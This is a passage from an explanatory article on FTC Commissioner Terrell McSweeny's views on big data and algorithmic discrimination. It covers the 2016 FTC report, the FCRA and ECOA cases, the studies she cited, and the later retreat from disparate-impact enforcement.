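# Terrell McSweeny on big data, algorithmic discrimination and consumer protection at the FTC

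## McSweeny's role at the FTC and the making of the 2016 report

Terrell McSweeny is an American lawyer who served on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, from April 2014 to April 2018. In speeches and interviews from those years, she argued that companies that use data to decide who gets credit, a home or a job can discriminate unintentionally, and that they should test for this. The Commission addressed the same subject in its 2016 report, *Big Data: A Tool for Inclusion or Exclusion?*, which McSweeny voted for. Speaking for herself, she went further than the report on some points.

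Big data means large, varied collections of consumer data and the analysis used to make predictions about people from them. The Commission attributed its rise to near-constant collection from many sources, a steep fall in the cost of storage and new methods for finding connections. It also described big data by the common "three Vs" of volume (how much data there is), velocity (how fast companies can gather and use it) and variety (how many kinds they can combine). Variety makes many of the predictions possible because a company can combine previously separate records, such as purchases and location, and infer something about a person that neither record contains.

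An eligibility decision determines whether, or on what terms, a person gets credit, a job, insurance, housing or a similar benefit. A protected class is a group defined by a trait that a law forbids discriminating on, such as race, sex or age.

A credit score is a familiar example of using data to decide eligibility. Suppose a man applies for a car loan and his file shows two late card payments in the past year. The lender's software compares him with earlier borrowers who had similar records and calculates a score from how many of them repaid. His score falls below the lender's cut-off, so the lender turns him down based on how those borrowers behaved, without anyone assessing him individually. The Commission described newer products that work the same way but may use a zip code, social media activity or shopping history instead of payment history, comparing the applicant with other people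 who share those characteristics.

### A seat on the Commission

When the FTC welcomed McSweeny, it noted that she had worked for Joe Biden in the Senate and the White House and then as chief counsel for competition policy in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The Senate confirmed her 95 to 1 on 9 April 2014, for a term that ended on 25 September 2017. Commissioners may stay until a successor arrives, and she stayed another seven months. In her resignation notice, *Statement of Commissioner Terrell McSweeny* (2018), she gave 28 April 2018 as her last day.

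The FTC has five seats by law, and no more than three may go to members of one party. Commissioners decide by majority vote whether to sue a company, accept a settlement or publish a report. A single commissioner cannot open a case or bind a business, but she can speak, write a separate statement and try to persuade her colleagues. In *Is Information Market Power?* (2016), an interview at Brookings, a Washington think tank, McSweeny said that most votes were unanimous and disagreement was rare. When she left the FTC, she counted more than 500 unanimous votes with her Republican colleague Maureen Ohlhausen.

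The Commission's powers are civil. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter (2020), in *Remarks of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter on Algorithmic and Economic Justice*, a later commissioner's speech, drew the line between the agency's concern with economic justice and the criminal justice system. Within that limit the FTC can study a market, advise businesses and sue a company it believes has broken the law. McSweeny (2017), in *Consumer Protection in the Age of Connected Everything*, pointed to a suit that the agency had brought a month earlier against D-Link, a maker of home routers, over poor security. It can also settle. By 2016 it had obtained several consent decrees, which are settlements with binding terms, from data brokers that advertised their profiles of consumers for screening employees and tenants. (Data brokers are companies that gather personal information from many places and sell it.)

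The FTC can also write some rules, but the procedure for rules on unfair or deceptive practices is slow. McSweeny (2016), in *The Challenge of New Technologies at a Time of Transition*, described the agency as working primarily through enforcement, which means it usually acts after a harm has occurred. At Brookings she called this a generally good model, though she wanted rules in advance where there was evidence of market failure.

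Which law applies depends on what the decision is about, and the work falls to several agencies. At the time of the 2016 report the division was roughly this:

| Law | What it covers | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) | Accuracy, access, correction and notice for reports used in eligibility decisions | FTC, alongside the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and bank regulators |
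| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) | Discrimination in credit by race, sex, age, marital status and other listed traits | FTC for many lenders that are not banks; the Bureau, bank regulators and the Justice Department for others |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive acts or practices across most of commerce | FTC |
| Fair Housing Act | Discrimination in housing | Department of Housing and Urban Development; Justice Department |
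| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Discrimination in employment by race, color, religion, sex or national origin | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; Justice Department for state and local employers |

The Commission listed six federal equal opportunity laws in the 2016 report, including statutes on disability, age and genetic information. The FTC enforced only one of them, ECOA, which covers discrimination in credit. In housing, the FTC can use FCRA to pursue a company that sells a landlord a tenant-screening score full of errors. But if the landlord uses an accurate score to keep out Black applicants, the case falls under the Fair Housing Act, which other agencies enforce.

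In the December 2016 speech, McSweeny pointed out other gaps in the FTC's jurisdiction. It did not cover common carriers, such as telephone companies, and it excluded many universities and health systems because they are nonprofits. She preferred overlapping enforcement, with "more than one cop on the beat".

### From seminar to report

Work on the 2016 report began before McSweeny arrived. On 19 March 2014, three weeks before the Senate confirmed her, FTC staff held a seminar on alternative scoring products, the scores that data brokers sell for purposes beyond those of ordinary credit scores. According to the FTC's *Alternative Scoring Products* (2014), speakers described scores used for marketing, as well as scores that predict whether a person has committed identity fraud, whether a transaction will be fraudulent, and how risky a mortgage application is. A score used to target advertising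 and one used to help decide a mortgage can come from similar data but fall under quite different laws.

In May 2014 the Commission published a separate study of data brokers, and the White House published a review of big data. The 2016 report took its title from a public workshop held on 15 September 2014. The workshop's four panels covered current uses of big data, potential uses, how equal opportunity and consumer protection laws apply, and best practices for protecting consumers.

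The speakers disagreed on how serious the problem was. According to Nextgov's news report on the day, *FTC Investigates 'Discrimination by Algorithm'*, Chairwoman Edith Ramirez promised action against businesses that used big data to target poor and minority consumers unfairly. Commissioner Julie Brill objected to data brokers' marketing categories for consumers, such as "urban scrambler", which she thought could steer vulnerable people toward high-interest loans. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied that the mere possibility of a problem was not enough, given the many opportunities to use data for good.

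The Commission also received 65 public comments. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group for low-income consumers, commented in August 2014, before the workshop, and the US Chamber of Commerce commented at the end of October, after it. Other comments came from trade groups, academics, think tanks and private citizens. Drafting then took more than a year. In *Tech for Good*, a September 2015 speech, McSweeny (2015) said the Commission was still working on the text. The Commission published the report on 6 January 2016 after a 4 to 0 vote, with one separate statement, by Ohlhausen.

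The Commission organized its account around a life cycle of data in four phases:

1. Collection. Companies gather scraps of information as people browse, shop, use apps and carry connected devices. Some of it comes from tracking cookies, which follow a person from one website to another, and some from offline sources such as loyalty cards, warranty cards and surveys.
2. Compilation and consolidation. Advertising networks, social media companies, banks, retailers and data brokers merge these scraps. Some data brokers hold billions of data elements covering nearly every US consumer.
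3. Analysis. Descriptive analysis summarizes patterns already in the data. Predictive analysis uses a statistical model to produce new data, for instance by assigning to one person the qualities of others who look statistically similar. A retailer might model its customers' past purchases and searches, then estimate how likely a new shopper is to buy at each of several prices.
4. Use. A company acts on the result, by making an offer, setting a price or turning someone down.

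The 2016 report concentrates on the fourth phase. The data broker study had already covered the first three within that industry, and the Commission left notice, consumer choice and data security largely to other work. The report is also limited to commercial uses of consumer information, apart from a few outside examples, and to the effects on low-income and underserved people. The focus on the fourth phase makes sense because a person loses a loan or a job only when somebody acts on a prediction. But the report does not keep entirely to that phase. The Commission also asks companies whether their data leave out certain populations, which depends on what they collected.

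The report is guidance and created no new rules or duties. The Commission wrote it to educate businesses about existing laws and relevant research, and to offer suggestions. For each statute, the Commission repeated that whether a practice breaks the law depends on the facts of the case.

Law firms that advise companies interpreted the report differently. In *FTC Report Examines Legal and Policy Considerations for Big Data Analytics*, WilmerHale told clients that the Commission had proposed no new law or policy, but treated the report as a warning that existing statutes might already apply to some uses of big data. BakerHostetler's *FTC Report on Big Data Outlines Usage* was more reassuring to industry, observing that the Commission had applied current law without stretching it and had not searched for gaps in regulation. The two readings are compatible, since the report gave companies already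 in breach of FCRA or ECOA reason to worry in January 2016 but announced no new obligations for companies whose practices existing statutes didn't cover.

### McSweeny's own statements

The report names four commissioners: Ramirez, Brill, Ohlhausen and McSweeny. The fifth seat was vacant. McSweeny wrote no separate statement, so her vote shows that she accepted the text as the Commission's. It would be a mistake to credit her personally with any particular sentence of it, or to attribute the views in her speeches to the Commission. Her speeches carry a disclaimer that the views are hers alone, and at Brookings she repeated this aloud, adding that such disclaimers were how commissioners kept on good terms across party lines.

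The difference shows even in how she described the report. McSweeny (2016), in *TecNation 2016*, called FCRA an antidiscrimination statute. The Commission had treated it under a separate heading from the equal opportunity laws, as a law chiefly about the accuracy of consumer reports and people's access to them. The label is her own, but it makes sense as a remark about what FCRA can do for people whom bad data shuts out.

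Her main public statements on the subject run as follows:

- 10 September 2015, at Google's Washington office. McSweeny backed audits and human oversight of automated decisions, which civil rights groups had proposed the year before, and called for "responsibility by design".
- 1 February 2016, at Brookings. Less than four weeks after the report came out, she raised the question it had not set out to answer, whether existing laws give enough protection against automated discrimination. She also asked whether companies needed "data ethics by design", her phrase for building fairness checks into a product from the start and acting on what they find.
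- 20 September 2016, at TecNation, an event at the US Chamber of Commerce. She used the phrase again, now as something companies should have.
- 19–20 October 2016, at an AI policy event in Washington. ITIF's *Data Innovation Day 2016* (2016) lists her as a speaker, as does the FTC's own calendar (2016); the host was the Center for Data Innovation, directed by the same Daniel Castro who had urged caution at the 2014 workshop. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted her as saying that companies using AI must also invest in people who can explain it. A line in the article about future regulations requiring ethics in products is the reporter's paraphrase and weaker evidence of her view.
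- 1 December 2016, to communications lawyers. Speaking after the presidential election, she cautioned that people tend to overestimate the accuracy of algorithms because the tools are so powerful.
- 3 February 2017, at New York Law School. Here the phrase became "ethics by design" and acquired a list of six basic requirements. McSweeny's text also appeared in the school's law review.
- 2018, in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*. McSweeny (2018), in *Psychographics, Predictive Analytics, Artificial Intelligence, & Bots*, turned to voter targeting, disinformation and faked video, and asked whether the FTC was keeping pace. The journal's note on the author describes her as a former commissioner. In the opening pages she wrote of the limits of a largely self-regulatory American approach to consumer data, and suggested that regulators and platforms alike might be badly underestimating the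 risks of automated technology.

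## How data-driven decisions can exclude people

In her September 2015 speech, McSweeny argued that algorithms that look neutral can still perpetuate people's biases. The FTC explained in the 2016 report how this can happen. Errors and biases can enter when a company chooses its data, when it defines the problem it wants to solve, and when it acts on the result. From that research the Commission drew four questions for companies to ask themselves:

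1. Is the data set representative?
2. Does the model account for biases?
3. How accurate are the predictions?
4. Does relying on them raise ethical or fairness concerns?

### People missing from the data

Boston released a smartphone app called Street Bump so that drivers' phones could report potholes to the city. As McSweeny told it, officials noticed after a few weeks that wealthy neighborhoods had far more reported hazards than poor ones. Wealthier residents had downloaded the app and drove cars, while poorer residents often had no smartphone and took the bus. If the city had followed the reports, it would have repaired the wrong streets first. McSweeny said the app was making inequality worse.

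In the FTC's milder account, the Street Bump team recognized the gap, gave the app to city workers who cover all of Boston, and combined their data with the public's. The Commission said only that road services might have shifted toward richer areas if the city had kept relying on the original data. This version is safer, since neither account identifies a street that went unrepaired because of the app.

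The Commission's other example is Hurricane Sandy. Between 27 October and 1 November 2012, people sent more than 20 million tweets about the storm, with the most coming from Manhattan. Few came from Breezy Point, Coney Island and Rockaway, where the damage was worse but fewer residents had smartphones or used Twitter. Those who did ran out of battery during the long blackouts. Anyone who used the tweets to decide where to send help would have missed the people who needed it most.

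In lending, the people missing from the data include those who work partly outside the formal economy, those who guard their personal information, and those whom companies don't observe because they expect little profit from them. A lender that builds its model from people with long credit histories learns little about how others would repay, and may turn them down for that reason alone. Adding more data doesn't necessarily help, as the Commission pointed out, and it won't help if the new data cover the same people.

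### Bias inherited from past decisions

For most of the twentieth century, McSweeny said, banks and government agencies compiled data on where and to whom lenders could make loans and owners could sell houses. They used it to draw maps that cut communities off from credit by race and class, a practice known as redlining. She called this a discriminatory use of big data. When she discussed it again a year later, she added that the data was "collected through analog means".

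The comparison supports only part of her argument. Redlining shows how long the effects of a discriminatory data set can last. But McSweeny described the maps as enforcing segregation, so they are weak evidence that discrimination can be unintentional. Unintentional discrimination would come later, for example if a lender trained a model on old mortgage records in which residents of redlined areas held few loans and little property. The model would then give low scores to today's applicants from the same areas, even if nobody at the lender had ever seen the maps.

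An employer might set its hiring software to consider only graduates of "top tier" colleges. If admissions officers at those colleges once favored some groups over others, the FTC warned, the employer may import their bias into its own decisions. Qualified applicants who went to other colleges would then lose out. The same thing can happen when a company defines a good candidate by looking at its current successful employees, because the managers who hired them may have been biased.

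This problem is older than big data. The Commission cited a 1988 article about a hospital that used the records of earlier students to build a computer model for identifying good medical school applicants. The model reproduced the prejudices in earlier admission decisions.

Bias can also enter after a system is running. The Commission described a study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who searched for names on Google and Reuters. Names associated with Black Americans brought up ads for arrest records more often than names associated with white Americans did. Sweeney could not establish the cause, but suggested that people may have clicked on those ads more often when they searched for Black-sounding names. Software that favors ads with more clicks would then show them more often for those names, which would bring still more clicks.

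### Proxies for a protected trait

A proxy is a variable, such as a zip code, that stands in for a protected trait because the two are correlated. The FTC used commuting distance as an example in hiring. One company found that employees who lived closer to work stayed in their jobs longer. An employer could therefore use each applicant's address to predict how long that person would stay. A second company left distance out of its hiring algorithm because neighborhoods differ in racial composition and the factor might screen out applicants by race.

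Unlike the Street Bump data, the commuting data may be sound. People who live nearby may stay in their jobs longer. If so, the second company gave up some accuracy to avoid a result it thought unfair. The Commission's fourth question is about this choice, and the Commission advised companies to balance a model's predictive value against fairness. Zip codes raise the same problem in lending and housing, though a lender must also satisfy ECOA's legal test.

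Deleting race and sex from the data doesn't rule out discrimination, because other variables can reveal them. The Commission cited a study in which researchers combined Facebook "Likes" with limited survey information to predict a user's ethnic origin correctly 95 percent of the time and a male user's sexual orientation 88 percent of the time. Even careful analysts may use variables that act as proxies for such traits, and they may lack the information to find out. Some researchers also warned that a company could pass off deliberate discrimination as an accident of data mining.

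### Correlations that fail

Google Flu Trends estimated the number of flu cases from what people typed into Google. The company's team analyzed the 50 million most common search terms to find signs of an outbreak. The estimates looked accurate at first but later went badly wrong. One possible reason the FTC gave is that people also search for flu terms after a news story about an outbreak, even one on the other side of the world. The system could not distinguish those searches from searches prompted by illness.

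Rental data is closer to the Commission's concern than Flu Trends, which didn't cause anyone to lose a loan. Some lenders use rental payments to judge applicants who have little other credit history. But tenants have the right to withhold rent if the landlord doesn't provide heat or basic sanitation. When they do, the lender's model gives them a lower score, so they look like a bad risk for using a legal right. Tenants in badly kept buildings are the most exposed to this.

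A prediction can be good enough for advertising but far too crude for an eligibility decision, where errors do more harm. The Commission compared two invented cases. In the first, 30 percent of people who buy diapers respond to an ad for baby formula. The other 70 percent throw the ad away and lose almost nothing. In the second, people who don't use social media are 30 percent more likely to be identity thieves, so a fraud-detection tool flags them as risky. A wireless company then demands extra documents from anyone flagged, and honest customers who lack the documents can't get a phone contract.

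### Judging a person by the conduct of others

According to several comments to the FTC, some credit card companies had lowered customers' limits because other people who shopped at the same stores had repaid poorly. Even a customer who had never missed a payment could lose credit this way. The FTC had already settled with one card company, CompuCredit, over its failure to disclose a similar practice.

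Some of the Commission's critics replied that all statistical prediction works this way. They were largely right, since an ordinary credit score also compares an applicant with earlier borrowers. But the score uses the applicant's own late payments, which bear directly on whether he repays debts. Shopping at a particular store is much weaker evidence, and he has no reason to suspect that it counts. The Commission acknowledged that such models may make credit cheaper for some people while others who would have repaid are refused or pay more.

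None of the four questions directly addresses this problem. A company could have representative data and accurate averages and still misjudge many individuals. People cannot reliably avoid this by keeping their data private, because a company can make inferences about them from data that similar people have shared.

### The studies McSweeny cited

McSweeny pointed to four findings by other people as evidence. They date from about 2012 to 2015 and describe how online services behaved then.

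She took the first from Northeastern University. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, tested ten general retailers and six travel sites. They had more than 300 people run the same searches from their own browsers, and they also created fake accounts that differed in a single feature, such as the type of browser. Because two shoppers can see different results when stock changes or their requests reach different data centers, the researchers ran one of the setups twice and measured how much the results differed. They counted only differences above that level as personalization, and found some on nine of the 16 sites.

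McSweeny summarized the study as showing that prices could depend on the type or location of a shopper's device. The claim about device type has support, because Home Depot and Travelocity changed search results for people on mobile devices. But the claim about location does not come from this study, since Hannak and colleagues ran their automated searches from Boston and said they did not examine location.

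They also distinguished price discrimination, in which shoppers see different prices for the same item, from steering, in which a site shows them different items or changes the order. Expedia and Hotels.com steered users. Science News' *E-commerce sites personalize search results to maximize profits* (2014) reported that the two sites were running tests that pushed some users toward cheaper products and others toward more expensive ones. This is unequal treatment, but it doesn't show that any protected class was treated worse.

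At Brookings, McSweeny mentioned staplers whose price varied with the customer's distance from a Staples store. The finding comes from a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* investigation. The Conversation's *Buyer beware*, written by one of the Northeastern researchers, said it showed that Staples charged different prices according to users' location. The FTC cited the same investigation and explained how poor people might pay more. Affluent areas may have more physical stores competing for customers, so an online retailer has reason to charge less there. It could then charge poorer neighborhoods more without using any data on income or race. The investigation is good evidence that prices varied by place, but whether poorer customers paid more depends on where the stores are.

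The study of career-coaching ads had the strongest design. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) created 1,000 simulated users and set half to female and half to male on Google's ad settings page. All the users visited the same 100 employment websites and then collected the ads that Google placed on the *Times of India* site. The simulated men saw ads for a coaching service for executive jobs paying "$200k+" 1,852 times, and the simulated women saw them 318 times. The researchers assigned gender at random and kept everything else the same, so the only explanations are the gender setting and chance, and chance is very unlikely (p < 0.00005).

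Datta and colleagues ran five gender experiments, and only this one, from May 2014, produced a statistically significant result. When they repeated it in July, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to simulated men, but that was too few to establish a difference. The researchers also could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them was responsible for the May result. McSweeny slightly overstated the finding when she said that women weren't seeing the coaching ads because they got ads unrelated to careers. The simulated women did see some coaching ads, and the ads most typical of their group included one for a job-listing service.

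The fourth finding is the hardest to assess. McSweeny said studies had shown that minority hosts earned less from homestay rentals than white hosts, even in the same or better neighborhoods, but she cited no source. Such a gap could come from guests who avoid minority hosts, from the prices hosts set, or from the way a website ranks listings. Earnings figures alone can't distinguish these causes, and only the last would be due to an algorithm.

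The four studies measured prices, ads and rental income, not eligibility decisions such as whether someone gets a loan, a lease or a job. The coaching ads come closest, since people can't pursue an opportunity they never hear about. The studies do support McSweeny's more modest point at Brookings that outsiders can sometimes detect an unequal result, but that it is "very difficult to unpack how that result happened". This was one of her reasons for wanting companies to test their own systems.

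### The benefits, and Ohlhausen's argument from competition

McSweeny did not think people should stop using data. At Brookings she admitted that people in consumer protection tend to dwell on the pitfalls, and said the discussion should begin with the benefits. One of her examples, almost the reverse of Street Bump, came from Chicago. Residents could track and request snowplows online, she said, and the University of Chicago used the results to map clusters of underserved blocks, so the city could see where to send pest control and road repair crews.

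In credit, the main benefit goes to people without conventional credit files. The FTC described RiskView, a score from the data company LexisNexis that adds education, professional licenses and property ownership to traditional public records such as bankruptcies. Someone who has never borrowed but holds a nursing license or owns a car may get a loan that an ordinary score would have ruled out. The Commission also cited an estimate from Fair Isaac, the company that produces FICO scores, that more than 50 million US adults don't have one. The same rent records that hurt a tenant who withholds rent may also help a neighbor who pays on time.

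Data can also expose mistaken hiring criteria. Xerox favored applicants with experience in similar jobs until its analysis showed that it had no bearing on productivity or on how long people stayed. Human judgment is also a poor standard of fairness. In an experiment the Commission cited, résumés with white-sounding names were 50 percent more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names.

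In a joint comment on the 2014 workshop, TechFreedom and the International Center for Law & Economics argued that credit scoring had replaced bankers' personal judgments and biases with a measure of who was a good risk, and that big data could go further in separating race from traits such as reliability. This is a real advantage over a prejudiced loan officer, but it assumes that the data can separate the two, which proxies for race make difficult.

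In her separate statement, Ohlhausen supported the FTC's report and accepted that inaccurate data were a legitimate concern, but she thought the critics had left out competition. She argued that businesses use big data to become more accurate. If one lender wrongly treats a group of reliable borrowers as bad risks, a rival with a better algorithm can profit by lending to them. As an example, she cited *Moneyball*, the book about a baseball team that succeeded by using statistics to find players whom others undervalued.

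Ohlhausen added that poorer people may have the most to gain from big data. Nearly all creditworthy people with high incomes already have credit files, so lenders can find them without it. Lower-income groups contain both good and bad risks, and better analysis can help lenders identify the good ones. She worried that too much attention to hypothetical harms would discourage the tools that could do this, and she asked for economic reasoning and empirical evidence instead. Her request was fair, because McSweeny's four studies had little to do with actual refusals.

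Her argument works best when people are missing from the data or a correlation does not hold. If a lender rejects everyone without a credit file, a competitor that collects rent records has a reason to lend to those who pay reliably. Even then the correction may be slow, because a lender finds out when a borrower defaults but seldom learns that someone it turned away would have repaid, so its own records understate the mistake. The competitor also needs different information, since two lenders that buy the same faulty score will refuse the same person.

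Competition does much less to discourage accurate predictions that rest on a proxy, because they contain no error that would make a company lose money. Suppose commuting distance does predict how long employees stay. An employer that stops using it for the sake of fairness may have to replace workers more often, while a rival that keeps using it saves money. Ohlhausen discussed the fear that big data might be too accurate, but she meant companies that understand their customers well enough to exploit them, as with lists of people likely to fall for scams. She did not address accurate predictions that shut out a protected class.

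Her argument also depends on competitive markets and on customers being able to take their business elsewhere. The FTC noted a 2015 White House finding that disadvantaged groups may face less competitive markets. In the Commission's wireless contract example, a customer whom the fraud tool flags may never learn why the company refused her, and she can't correct the information behind the flag even if it is wrong. She may try another company, but she can't know whether it uses the same tool.

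## How FCRA and ECOA apply to algorithmic decisions

In her September 2016 speech, McSweeny told businesses that statutes such as FCRA, which "have their origin in the brick and mortar world", also apply in the digital one. At Brookings, she questioned whether these laws were enough and asked whether anyone could even tell when automated discrimination was happening. She pointed to the FTC's enforcement of FCRA as work it had already done on discrimination.

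FCRA has no list of protected traits, so it is a strange example for McSweeny to call an antidiscrimination statute. The closest it comes is requiring employers to certify that they won't use a consumer report in a way that violates equal opportunity laws. ECOA forbids discrimination, but only in credit, so we have to ask separately whether each of these old laws is enough.

### When a score counts as a consumer report

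FCRA places duties on consumer reporting agencies, the companies that compile and sell consumer reports, and on the businesses that use those reports. Whether it covers an algorithm's score depends on the two-part definition of a consumer report. The agency's communication must bear on a consumer's personal characteristics or mode of living, and someone must use it, or expect to use it, as a factor in an eligibility decision about that consumer. Almost any fact about a person meets the first requirement, so most disputes about new kinds of score will be about the second.

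The FTC explained the distinction with two examples. In one, a woman applying for credit gives her zip code and information about her shopping and social media use. The lender removes her identifying information and sends the rest to an analytics firm. The firm analyzes the creditworthiness of people with the same zip code and similar habits and returns a score, knowing that the lender will use it for a credit decision. The Commission would probably treat that score as a consumer report.

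In the other example, a firm lists the average credit score for every zip code in the country. A store finds the list through a search engine and uses it to set its general lending policy. The Commission would probably not treat the list as a consumer report, because it doesn't relate to any particular consumer.

In either case, an applicant could lose credit because of her zip code. In the first, she gets a notice of the refusal and can see and dispute the information. In the second, she can only ask the store, in writing, to disclose the nature of the information that led to the refusal.

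The 2016 report announced no new rules, but footnote 85 marked a notable change of position. In 2011 FTC staff had written that information which does not identify a specific consumer is not a consumer report, even if a company uses it in part to decide eligibility. Under that reading, a lender could have avoided FCRA by deleting a name before sending off the file. In the footnote, the Commission said the staff's statement was not accurate. If a firm prepares a report for eligibility purposes about a particular consumer or group of consumers, such as everyone who has applied for credit, it is a consumer report even without their names.

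A larger remaining gap is that FCRA does not apply when a company makes decisions about its customers using data from its own dealings with them. If an outside firm regularly evaluates such data for companies' eligibility decisions, that firm probably becomes a consumer reporting agency, but a company that does the analysis itself is not covered. This favors large companies, which have the most data of their own. The card companies that cut customers' limits because of where they shopped may have been exempt, if they relied only on their own purchase records.

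### The FCRA cases

The FTC described four settlements to show how far FCRA extends. Spokeo, an online data broker, combined information from hundreds of sources, including social networks, into profiles that covered people's hobbies, ethnicity and religion. It marketed the profiles to human resources departments and paid $800,000 to settle in 2012. Instant Checkmate advertised its data for screening employees and tenants, and bought Google ads that appeared when people searched for background checks on "nannies" or "maids". It paid $550,000. Both companies had posted disclaimers that they were not consumer reporting agencies and that customers could not use the data for eligibility decisions. The disclaimers did not protect them, because the companies invited that use in their marketing.

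Time Warner Cable and Sprint were users of consumer reports. Time Warner Cable used them to decide which customers had to pay a deposit, and the FTC alleged that the company failed to tell those customers why. It paid $1.9 million in a December 2013 case. Sprint put customers with lower credit scores into a program with an extra monthly fee and, according to the FTC, did not give them proper notice. In October 2015, it agreed to pay $2.95 million.

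Only the Sprint case fell within McSweeny's term. The FTC announced the Instant Checkmate settlement on 9 April 2014, the day the Senate confirmed her, but the government had filed the complaint on 24 March.

The FTC did not allege discrimination in any of the four cases. Even with Spokeo, which offered employers profiles listing ethnicity and religion, it charged that the company had not complied with FCRA. The cases are good evidence that the FTC could use an old statute against new kinds of data business, but weak evidence that it had dealt with discrimination, which was the topic when McSweeny brought up FCRA at Brookings.

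FCRA gives the FTC a role in housing and employment because companies that screen tenants or job applicants are consumer reporting agencies. An employer that plans to reject someone because of a consumer report must notify her before it acts, and again afterward. If the report lists another person's conviction, she has a chance to correct it. But the notice doesn't show how other applicants fared, and she has nothing to correct if the employer rejected her because of a zip code that was reported accurately.

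### Disparate treatment and disparate impact under ECOA

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, and an accurate prediction does not excuse it. As the FTC explained, a lender cannot refuse to lend to single people, or offer them worse terms than married people, even if its data show that single people repay less often. The FTC had sued lenders that allegedly ignored income from public assistance, and others that combined the incomes of married couples but not those of unmarried joint applicants. A large statistical gap between groups that neutral factors don't explain can itself be circumstantial evidence of disparate treatment.

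Disparate impact covers rules that are neutral on their face. Standards vary from one law to another, but the Commission's general account has three steps:

1. Does the practice have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected class?
2. If so, does it further a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, could the company reasonably meet that need by other means with a less disparate effect?

A practice is unlawful if it fails at the second step, or if such an alternative exists at the third.

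Suppose a lender receives 500 applications from each of two ethnic groups and decides them with a rule based on zip codes. A model that doesn't use zip codes predicts defaults equally well and costs no more to run.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zip-code rule | 300 of 500 (60%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Alternative model | 290 of 500 (58%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.86 |

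At the first step, the zip-code rule produces a gap of 18 percentage points, about 5.7 standard errors, which is almost certainly not due to chance. At the second step, the lender shows that the rule predicts who will default. The lender loses at the third step because the alternative serves the same need and reduces the gap to eight points.

ECOA does not set a ratio at which a disparity becomes unlawful. Employment lawyers often use a "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but the second model's ratio of 0.86 would not protect it from challenge under ECOA. Its gap is still about 2.5 standard errors, so the lender might have to defend it in the same way as the first.

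The FTC had used disparate impact against lenders before the 2016 report. In cases from 2008 and 2009, it alleged that two mortgage companies had failed to monitor loan officers properly, and that minority borrowers paid higher prices as a result. Neither credit characteristics nor legitimate risk factors explained the difference.

### Credit advertising and reasons for refusal

Advertising is harder to fit into ECOA because the consumer has not yet applied for credit. Suppose a single woman would qualify for a prime credit card, but a lender infers from its data that single women tend to apply for subprime cards, and so shows her ads only for the subprime card. Refusing her the prime card because she is single would clearly be illegal. The Commission thought that targeting an ad was unlikely to violate ECOA by itself if anyone could apply for the offer, unless the lending that followed showed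 disparate treatment or an unjustified disparate impact. It still advised caution, because Regulation B prohibited statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying on a prohibited basis, and the Justice Department had sometimes cited a lender's choice of advertising as evidence of discrimination.

A lender must also give a rejected applicant specific reasons. In another footnote, the Commission conceded that this "may be challenging" when the reasons involve big data. The difficulty is greatest for lenders that cannot explain their own models. This duty complements FCRA, since an applicant can use an FCRA notice to check the data and the statement of reasons to learn why the lender rejected her.

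### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In 2016 the FTC, with votes from both parties, treated disparate impact as an established part of ECOA. It still took a similar view of automated systems in April 2024, when it joined other agencies in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). The agencies warned that such systems can correlate data with protected classes and produce discriminatory outcomes.

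On 7 August 2026, the FTC issued its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, which said it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context. The statement follows Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, in which President Trump set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to deprioritize its enforcement. The FTC approved the statement 2 to 0 and also agreed to ease some compliance obligations under three earlier settlements involving car dealers.

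The order had already affected the FTC's case against Asbury, a group of car dealers. The FTC sued Asbury in August 2024, alleging that it discriminated against Black and Latino customers. By July 2025 the Commission had dropped the ECOA count, explaining that it lacked evidence of disparate treatment and that the order ruled out a disparate impact claim.

Since 1977, Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau writes, had included an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. The Bureau's final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the test and declared that ECOA does not provide for it. According to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a client note from the law firm Husch Blackwell, the Bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026.

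The new rule still covers some proxies. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a lender violates it by designing or applying a neutral criterion as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected trait. A lender that picks zip codes to keep out Black applicants is therefore still liable, but the lender in the invented example, which picked them because they predict default, is not. At Brookings, McSweeny was concerned about the second kind of lender, whose algorithm is "completely benign on its face" but has a discriminatory impact.

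The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, which now covers only statements, including images, that a lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms on a prohibited basis. Encouraging one group no longer counts as discouraging another, so the woman who sees only subprime ads has even less legal protection than she did in 2016. Lenders must still give specific reasons for a refusal.

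### The dispute over ECOA's text

The legal argument for the retreat predates the executive order. Ferguson (2024) made it before he became the FTC's chairman, in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which he wrote in a case against Coulter, an Arizona car dealer. He relied on *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court said an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actor's mindset, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids practices that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, and Title VII forbids those that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee. ECOA, by contrast, only makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a listed trait.

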